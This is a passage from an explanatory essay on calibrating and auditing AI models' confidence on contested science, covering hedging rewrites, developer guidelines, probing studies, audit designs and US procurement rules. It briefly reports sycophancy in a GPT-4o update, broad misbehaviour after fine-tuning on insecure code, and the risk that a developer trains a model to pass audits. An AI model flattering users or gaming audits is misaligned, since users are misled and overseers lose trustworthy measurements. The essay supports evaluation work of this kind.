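A developer can also correct the wording after the model has answered. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, built a list of hedging phrases and used three small language models in place of human readers to measure how confident each phrase sounded. For each answer, their system estimates the original model's confidence, for example from agreement between 20 repeated answers. It then adjusts the estimate, finds the five phrases whose confidence levels are closest to the adjusted value, and has another model use them to rewrite the answer.

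The adjustment follows a curve fitted to answers already marked right or wrong:

$$\mu' = \sigma\bigl(w \cdot \mathrm{logit}(\mu) + b\bigr),$$

where $\mu$ is the original confidence, $\mu'$ is the corrected one, $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability, and $w$ and $b$ are fitted numbers. With agreement as the confidence signal, the rewriting reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59% on three sets of questions. It worked better than simply telling models to hedge. Curves fitted to one set also helped on the others, cutting the error by 30% to 62%.

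This success across subjects may not carry over to contested science, because the same curve applies to every claim. Yeh and colleagues found that a curve fitted to one set could even work better than one fitted to the test set itself, provided that the model's errors ran in the same direction on both. Suppose slanted training has left a model at 0.9 both for "some plastic reaches the brain" and for "plastic in the arteries causes heart attacks". A curve with $w = 0.5$ and $b = 0$ would lower both to 0.75, which is too low for the first and probably too high for the second. Correcting the slant would take a separate curve for each topic, fitted to marked answers on that topic.

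### Written principles

Developers also write guidelines for how their assistants should treat disputed subjects, and use them in training. In its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to handle political and social topics with factual accuracy, neutral rather than loaded terms, and several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". Anthropic also says there that people's trust in AI should depend on whether that trust is warranted. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists "calibrated" among the document's standards of honesty.

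OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which defines how the company wants its models to behave, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI wants them to be objective by default and to avoid steering users with an agenda. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* records that the February 2025 version included the rules "Assume an objective point of view" and "Express uncertainty".

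To follow the rule about presenting multiple perspectives, a model must first judge whether experts have reached a consensus, and slanted training could distort that judgement. If advocacy-toned text has made the model highly confident that microplastics cause heart attacks, it may treat the claim as settled and give only one side. A model could also apply the rule too broadly and give false balance on whether any plastic enters the body.

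Both companies also let customers change much of this behaviour. OpenAI says users and developers can override most of the Spec's guidelines, and Anthropic says Claude should generally accommodate businesses that want different defaults, within the constitution's other limits. A supplement company could therefore ask for one-sided marketing, and the default of balance would not rule it out.

A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. The February 2025 Model Spec told models not to be sycophantic, but that April OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it doesn't want to train models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, because it would then be judging moral questions very broadly. A developer who chose the right confidence for every open scientific question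 would face a similar objection. Using judgements from several expert bodies, with their dates, would partly answer it.

### Balanced wording over a partisan structure

Training can produce balanced wording without removing what the model has learned about each side. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) studied this in politics by comparing two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one only pretrained and one that Meta had trained further into an assistant. Both completed 84 unfinished sentences on political, historical, scientific and everyday subjects. The pretrained version completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". The assistant version described the proposal neutrally, and on political subjects generally it listed several perspectives.

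Tam used a probe trained on the assistant's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction that separates Republican from Democratic tweets. Along this direction, activations for the 84 prompts covered a range of 1.75 in the pretrained version but only 0.40 in the assistant. Tam also identified five features that responded to partisan content, such as attacks on Joe Biden, and were sometimes active in the pretrained version but never in the assistant.

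Tam then added some of these features to the activations while the models wrote. When Tam added the feature for attacks on Biden, the pretrained version called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the assistant still described them neutrally. Tam concludes that the later training disconnected the partisan structure from the model's writing without erasing it, and that other things, such as a strong hint about the user's politics, might reconnect it.

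The evidence for disconnection is weaker than the evidence for balanced wording. The probe learned its direction from the assistant, so scores for the pretrained version may not measure partisanship, as Tam acknowledges. Adding a feature moved both versions' partisan scores by the same amount, but this was guaranteed, because adding the same vector to any activations shifts their score along a fixed direction by the same amount. The result therefore doesn't support Tam's inference that the structure still responds. Better evidence for that comes from Tam's earlier work, in which pushing the assistant along the full partisan direction reversed some of its stances. All of this concerns one small model, and Tam chose the five features by reading the tweets that activated them most.

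If contested science works similarly, an assistant could write an even-handed paragraph about microplastics and still lean to one side when a user asks for a yes or no. Tam suggests that the political lean other researchers have found in chat models may come from tests that force a choice. That could explain why a model that writes balanced text also shows a lean. The lean could still do harm, because users ask for choices too, such as whether to pay for a treatment to remove plastic from their blood.

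Faithful uncertainty tuning and retrieved hedges can't remove this kind of bias, since both are designed to preserve the content of the model's answers. Editing the training text or rewarding probabilities that match an expert reference could do more, because both act on the model's estimate itself. Neither is certain to change that estimate, since a model can learn to state 0.5 when asked for a probability and still recommend the treatment.

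### The case against hedging

Training a model to express more doubt can make its answers less useful. People usually ask a question because they have something to decide, and an answer full of qualifications may not help them decide. But an assistant can sometimes give firm advice even when the evidence is uncertain. If no trial has shown that a £10,000 treatment to remove plastic from the blood helps, an assistant can firmly advise a user not to buy it, while admitting that nobody knows whether the plastic does harm.

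A more serious problem is false doubt about settled matters. A model that learned to hedge on microplastics might also hedge on whether high doses of radiation cause cancer, which would mislead users and give people who deny the evidence something to quote. Faithful uncertainty tuning showed a mild form of this problem. When it worsened the match between the model's wording and its consistency, the match dropped most on questions the model had answered consistently, and the new answers were less decisive than they should have been. Developers should test settled and open questions together, and reject a method that lowers confidence on both.

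The main argument for hedging is that people act on confident wording. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), bilingual participants saw difficult geography questions, each with the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. They relied on about 65% of the strongly worded answers and a smaller share of the hedged ones.

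Rathi and colleagues estimated the danger by multiplying this reliance rate by the share of a model's strongly worded answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o in English, the figures were 66% and 11%, giving a 7% chance that a person would rely on a wrong, strongly worded answer. For Llama 3.1 8B in Japanese, the result was 55%. These are rough estimates for models from 2024. The error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia, so the calculation assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often. The danger could be greater on contested science, because users can't look up whether microplastics cause dementia the way they can look up a capital city.

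The effect of a hedge depends on the language. The models hedged more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do, but the same bilingual participants were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese, so the extra hedges gave them little protection. A developer could state probabilities as numbers instead. Eikema and colleagues found that a version of their model that predicted a number matched its own consistency slightly better than the versions that used words. Giving a reason may also work better across languages than hedging. Readers of any language can understand from "The method can mistake fat for plastic" why they should be careful, but how they interpret "possibly" depends on how often people around them use the word.

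## Auditing a model for slant on open questions

After trying one of these remedies or fine-tuning an assistant on new text, a developer needs to check how the change affected the model's confidence. An auditor asks the model the same questions before and after the change and compares both sets of answers with a reference confidence. The main difficulties are choosing questions that can reveal a slant and ruling out other reasons for a shift.

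### Choosing the questions

The questions should range from settled to wide open. Suppose the new text consists of articles warning about microplastics. An auditor might include these.

| Question | State of the evidence | What a change would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Do human brains contain some plastic? | Fairly well supported | A drop suggests false doubt |
| Does plastic in the arteries cause heart attacks? | Open | A rise suggests a slant towards harm |
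| Are microplastics in food harmless? | Open | A fall suggests the same slant |
| Does unprocessed red meat cause bowel cancer? | Open, but absent from the new text | A general drift in confidence |
| Do high doses of radiation cause cancer? | Settled: yes | A drop suggests false doubt |
| Do 5G signals break bonds in human DNA? | Settled: no | A rise suggests credulity |

Covering both directions of advocacy separates a slant from a general rise in confidence, just as asking about a claim and its denial does.

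Settled questions are useful for detecting false doubt but are poor controls for measuring drift, because a probability that starts at 0.99 has almost no room to rise. The auditor therefore also needs open questions on subjects the new text never mentions, with starting probabilities close to those of the questions the text addresses.

Before seeing any answers, the auditor should write down a reference confidence for each question, using dated expert judgements, and leave a copy with someone else. An auditor who has already seen a model answer 0.70 can usually find an expert who agrees. The developer shouldn't see the questions, because it could train the model to pass.

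### Collecting the answers

Asking the model for a probability gives the simplest comparison. The auditor should ask about each claim and its denial, use several wordings, and repeat each request.

Most users never ask for a number, so the audit also needs ordinary written answers. Scoring how sure each sentence sounds will catch a change in tone but not a change in which findings the model mentions. To catch that, the auditor can list the findings a fair answer should include. For the brain study, the list might include the problem with fat, the rise in polypropylene and the possibility that dementia lets plastic in. A judge then checks whether each item appears. A language model should do this better than it would find omissions without a list, since models are poor at noticing what is missing.

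The auditor should also put the open questions as a neutral user, a worried one and a sceptic, to keep sycophancy apart from slant.

### Reading a before-and-after comparison

Suppose the auditor asks the model for the probability of harm on 50 open questions that the training text addressed and 50 controls that it did not. The averages below are invented.

| Questions | Before training | After training | Change |
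|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed by the text | 0.55 | 0.70 | +0.15 |
| Controls | 0.50 | 0.53 | +0.03 |

The shift attributable to the text is the change on the questions it addressed minus the change on the controls:

$$(0.70 - 0.55) - (0.53 - 0.50) = 0.12.$$

Economists call this a difference in differences. The subtraction removes anything that affected all the questions equally, such as a tendency to give higher numbers after any fine-tuning. If the changes on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the result is $0.15\sqrt{1/50 + 1/50} = 0.03$, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.18. That interval is too narrow if many of the questions are near-copies. It also doesn't account for how much the result would vary if the developer trained again on the same text.

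Subtracting the 0.03 rise in answers to the control questions can remove too much. If author inference is occurring, training on an advocate's prose also makes a model surer about unrelated subjects, so the slant may have caused part of that rise. Training another copy on neutral text about the same findings would help to settle this. If that copy's answers to the control questions also rise by 0.03, the likely cause is fine-tuning in general.

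A shift of 0.12 may have moved the model towards the reference confidence, so it doesn't show that calibration got worse. Users see the actual answers, so the auditor should compare the answers before and after training, 0.55 and 0.70, with the reference, without adjusting for the controls. The gap grew from 0.05 to 0.20 if the reference is 0.50, but shrank from 0.15 to zero if it is 0.70. Training on one-sided articles made the model's average answer more accurate if the reference is above 0.625, the midpoint between the two answers.

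The auditor should compare the model's answers with the references question by question, because averages can hide errors that cancel. A model that answers 0.70 to two questions whose references are 0.90 and 0.50 matches the average reference exactly, even though it is off by 20 points on each question.

Training on advocacy articles can also move a model's confidence closer to the reference without giving the model new evidence. Such articles would have raised its confidence just as far if the reference had been 0.50. An audit report should therefore give both the shift in confidence and the change in error. The shift measures how easily the text moved the model, which matters for the next batch of text even if this one did no harm.

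### A four-arm training test

The before-and-after comparison doesn't show whether selection or tone caused the shift. An auditor who can train models can find out by writing the same material in four versions and training a separate copy of the model on each. The results below are invented.

| Average probability of harm | Neutral tone | Advocacy tone |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced selection | 0.56 | 0.59 |
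| One-sided selection | 0.62 | 0.73 |

With a neutral tone, one-sided selection adds 0.06. With balanced selection, an advocate's tone adds 0.03. If the two effects simply added up, the copy trained on text with both features would reach 0.65, but it reaches 0.73. The extra 0.08 is the interaction:

$$0.73 - 0.62 - 0.59 + 0.56 = 0.08.$$

Because the interaction is so large, the effect of tone can't be given as a single number. It is 0.03 when the contrary findings are present and 0.11 when they are missing. One explanation is that contrary findings keep the model from copying the confident wording. Another is that an advocate is easier to recognise from selection and tone together than from either alone, which would strengthen author inference. Under either explanation, a developer could remove most of the harm by restoring the missing findings, even if the tone stayed the same.

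A negative interaction would mean that the two features together have less effect than the sum of their separate effects. The model might be discounting text that is obviously advocacy, or its probability might be too close to 1 to rise by the full sum. Suppose the balanced, neutral copy gives a probability of 0.80 and each feature alone raises it to 0.90. Adding the effects predicts 1.00 for both together, so a result of 0.95 looks like a negative interaction. But each feature multiplies the original odds of 4 to 1 by 2.25, and applying both gives about 20 to 1, or 0.95, so there is no interaction in log-odds. The auditor should check whether an interaction persists in log-odds before explaining it.

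The versions are hard to write without changing more than intended. Removing the contrary findings makes the one-sided text shorter. Neutral text on an unrelated subject is a safer filler than favourable findings, which would either add evidence or repeat what is already there. A change of tone can also change the content by accident. For example, the wellness version of the food-safety answer printed by Graham and colleagues lost its warning about *Listeria*. Someone should check the versions fact by fact.

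An audit needs several models per version. If repeated training runs on the same text differ with a standard deviation of 0.03, the interaction estimated from four models, one per version, has a standard error of 0.06, and a result of 0.08 could easily be due to chance. With five models per version, the standard error falls to about 0.027. Even then, the 0.03 effect of tone on balanced text would be only about one and a half standard errors from zero.

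### Previewing the effect with a prompt

Before training, a developer can put a few of the proposed training examples in the original model's prompt and run the audit questions. Graham and colleagues did this with five random draws of five examples each and got similar results from every draw. On subjects where the examples shifted the model's answers, fine-tuning tended to shift them further in the same direction.

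The preview is less reliable when it shows little or no effect, as with the right-leaning economics answers. Graham and colleagues also tried the method on other teams' datasets. With a dataset that trains a model to claim to be conscious, the prompted model scored 27.4%, close to the 31.5% measured after fine-tuning. With a dataset of insecure computer code, the prompt did not reproduce the broad misbehaviour that fine-tuning causes. They count this as a correct result because prompting could not override the model's safety training, but a developer relying on the preview to decide whether to use the data would have had no warning of the misbehaviour.

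Describing the author in the prompt is a poor substitute for showing examples, because an instruction to adopt the conscious persona raised the score to 82.3%, far more than training did. A developer should therefore treat a shift in the preview as a reason to change the text or test further, and still audit the trained model if the preview shows no shift.

### Searching for unhedged claims

A fixed list of questions can't reveal a slant on a subject the auditor never considered. An automated search can cover more subjects, but it produces false alarms. Suppose an auditor tests 100 topics and the model is overconfident on 10 of them. A test that catches 80% of real problems and wrongly flags 5% of the other topics will report, on average, 8 real problems and 4.5 false ones. About 36% of the findings are then wrong, even though each test used the usual 5% threshold. The expected share of reported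 findings that are false is called the false discovery rate.

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe DISCO, a search method from Google DeepMind, in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*. DISCO searches in rounds and keeps the false discovery rate below a chosen limit. In one test, the researchers used it to look for disputed subjects on which a model answers without hedging. The instructions suggested areas such as seed oils, fasting and the collapse of Bronze Age societies.

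1. One language model proposes a pattern, for example that the target model answers questions about a certain kind of diet without hedging, or returns to an earlier proposal.
2. It fixes the statistical test before anyone writes a question.
3. A separate call, which cannot see earlier answers, writes 20 questions.
4. The target model answers them, and a program counts the answers that contain no hedges at all.
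5. The test measures the evidence that more than 33% of such answers are unhedged.

Each round produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the pattern isn't real. DISCO converts it into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 when the pattern isn't real:

$$E = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1.$$

With $\kappa = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5. The e-values from repeated rounds on the same pattern multiply, so two rounds with p-values of 0.01 give a combined e-value of 25. Madras and colleagues compare this multiplication to betting one dollar against the claim that nothing is there and reinvesting the winnings.

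At the end, the method ranks the patterns by e-value. If it tested $K$ patterns and the limit on false discoveries is $\alpha$, it reports the top $k$ for the largest $k$ that satisfies

$$E_{(k)} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha k},$$

where $E_{(k)}$ is the $k$th largest e-value. Suppose the search tested ten patterns with a limit of 10%, and the largest e-values were 200, 60, 40 and 8, with the rest below 2. The thresholds for the top four are 100, 50, 33 and 25. The first three e-values pass and the fourth doesn't, so the method reports three patterns.

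Ordinary versions of this procedure require the auditor to fix $K$ in advance. A 30-round search could test up to 30 patterns, and setting $K = 30$ would triple the thresholds to 300, 150, 100 and 75. None of the patterns in the example would pass. DISCO can use the number of patterns it actually tested because the model that chooses the next pattern is told only whether the evidence on earlier ones is weak, moderate or strong. The guarantee can fail, with a probability that averaged about 5% in the hedging test.

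Madras and colleagues retested each finding with 100 new questions to estimate how many findings were real. They tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so the results are more informative about the search methods than about current assistants.

| Method | Findings per run | Confirmed on retest | Estimated false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to describe itself | 7.5 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
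| Sampling a fixed set of topics repeatedly | 7.5 | 1.1 | 1.00 |
| An agent that keeps a research log | 7.5 | 6.2 | 0.14 |
| Testing each pattern separately with e-values | 12.4 | 12.0 | 0.02 |
| DISCO | 12.0 | 11.7 | 0.01 |

The estimated rates come from a statistical correction, so they don't exactly match the share of findings that failed the retest. The table gives a strong reason not to ask a model where it is overconfident. It gives a weaker reason to choose DISCO over simpler testing, because separate tests did about as well here, though without DISCO's guarantee.

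A confirmed finding shows that more than a third of the model's answers to one kind of question contain no hedges, but the model may not be overconfident. The searching model decides which claims count as disputed, and nobody grades the evidence for them, so a firm answer to a nearly settled question would count as a fault. The 33% threshold is also an assumption about how often a well-calibrated model hedges. An auditor could use DISCO to find candidate subjects and then put them through the full comparison with expert references.

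### Answers based on conflicting documents

Many assistants search the web and answer from the documents they find. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures whether such an answer acknowledges disagreement among its sources. A language model splits the answer into single claims and labels whether each document supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim. Older measures accept a claim if any document supports it, so an answer that ignores every contradicting source can get a perfect score.

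ConflictScore has two versions. The count is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict. The ratio averages the share of dissenting documents over all $n$ claims,

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|D_i^-|}{|D_i^+| + |D_i^-|},$$

where $D_i^+$ and $D_i^-$ are the documents that support and contradict claim $i$. Lower is better for both. Suppose an answer claims that human brains contain some plastic, which four documents support, and that the amount has risen by half, which three support and one contradicts. The count is 0.5 and the ratio is $(0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125$. If the answer instead said that one study found a rise but critics suspect an error caused by fat, all four documents would support at least part of that claim. Partial support is enough, so both scores would fall to zero.

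The method correctly identified whether a claim had conflicting evidence in 93% of 2,293 labeled test cases. Liu and colleagues then had three models write short reports from documents that disagreed. About half the claims in the reports conflicted with some of the documents, and instructions to hedge and present all perspectives barely helped. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the share of such claims fell from 0.513 to 0.504 with brief instructions and 0.502 with detailed ones. For Qwen3-32B, the detailed instructions raised it from 0.539 to 0.558.

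Some of the conflict that ConflictScore reports may come from the method itself. It may split a balanced sentence, such as "the American team found a rise, and the German agency doubts the amounts", into two one-sided claims and count each as a conflict. It also gives every document equal weight, so ten reprints of a press release outweigh one careful critique. The most serious limitation for an audit of slant is that it can only detect disagreement within the documents supplied. If every retrieved article comes from the same side, a one-sided answer gets a perfect score. The auditor should therefore choose the documents rather than rely on the assistant's own search.

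### Where an audit can go wrong

Counting hedges rewards a model for hedging everything. In the DISCO test, an answer that put "may" in front of an alarming, baseless claim would pass. A better measure is the difference in hedging between open and settled questions. If a model hedges 90% of its answers on open questions and 85% on settled ones, its hedge count is high, but users can learn almost nothing from its hedges about which questions are open.

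A language model used as a judge may also rate slanted answers as neutral if it learned from the same slanted articles as the model under audit. Agreement among several judges doesn't rule this out, since they may all have learned from similar text. Madras and colleagues used the same model to search for patterns and to confirm them, so the retest might not catch a mistake in how that model interprets answers.

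An auditor can measure a judge's errors by mixing in answers that human experts have already graded. Suppose the judge flags 80% of the answers that experts call slanted and 10% of those they call balanced. If it flags 31% of the model's answers, the estimated share that is really slanted is

$$\frac{0.31 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 0.30.$$

The correction works only if the graded answers resemble the model's own. The graded answers should include some true but selective passages, because a judge that catches false claims may miss these. Blind labelling also helps check the test itself. In the study by Graham and colleagues, judges from six providers labelled the answer options without knowing the intended labels, and their labels matched the intended ones 92% of the time.

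The wording of a question changes the answer, so the auditor should ask each question in several wordings, use the same ones before and after training, and check whether the shift appears in most of them. If confidence rises with only one wording, that may only mean that the wording resembles the training text. Madras and colleagues likewise warn that a pattern found in a particular search may not hold when the questions are written differently.

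### What US government buyers ask for

Federal purchasing rules in the United States already require something close to calibration. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget director, sets out two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, for language models that agencies buy. Truth-seeking includes a duty to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The memorandum is still in force and lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise. An acquisition letter from the Department of Energy (2026) states that agencies must enforce both principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026 called compliance mandatory and supplied sample contract language.

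Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as a usage policy and a summary of the model, system or data. They may also ask how training affected factual accuracy, how the model's instructions handle contradictory information, and how the model scores on ambiguous questions compared with straightforward ones. The last comparison is the closest the memorandum comes to the audit described here. But the memorandum sets no standard test or pass mark, and a vendor could show that its model often acknowledges uncertainty by supplying one that hedges on everything.

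The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has adopted a softer contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective, and keeps the requirement about uncertainty. The government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and other factors it chooses.

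A government that audits models for slant should not be the only source of the confidence levels they are compared against, because its position can change without new evidence, as it did on low doses of radiation.

### Auditing closed training data

With a fully open model, anyone can check how one-sided the training text on a subject is. With a closed model, outsiders can study only the answers, unless the developer sells fine-tuning, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.1. In that case, outsiders can also run the four-arm test, which would show how the model reacts to new slanted text but not how much slanted text it had already learned from.

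Only the developer, or someone it lets in, can examine a closed training corpus. An outside auditor could write the search terms and the rules for classifying documents. The developer would then run the searches, apply the rules, and return counts of documents by subject and by the side they take, and the auditor would check a random sample on the developer's premises. Government buyers have some power to demand this, but Vought's memorandum advises agencies to avoid requiring sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable. Vendors would probably argue that training data is sensitive too.

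Buyers can still audit changes in a model's behaviour. According to Will, contractors must tell the government within seven days of a material change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful. An agency could then ask the new model a fixed set of questions and compare its answers with the old model's. It would need to have saved the old answers beforehand, because the vendor may have withdrawn that version by then.
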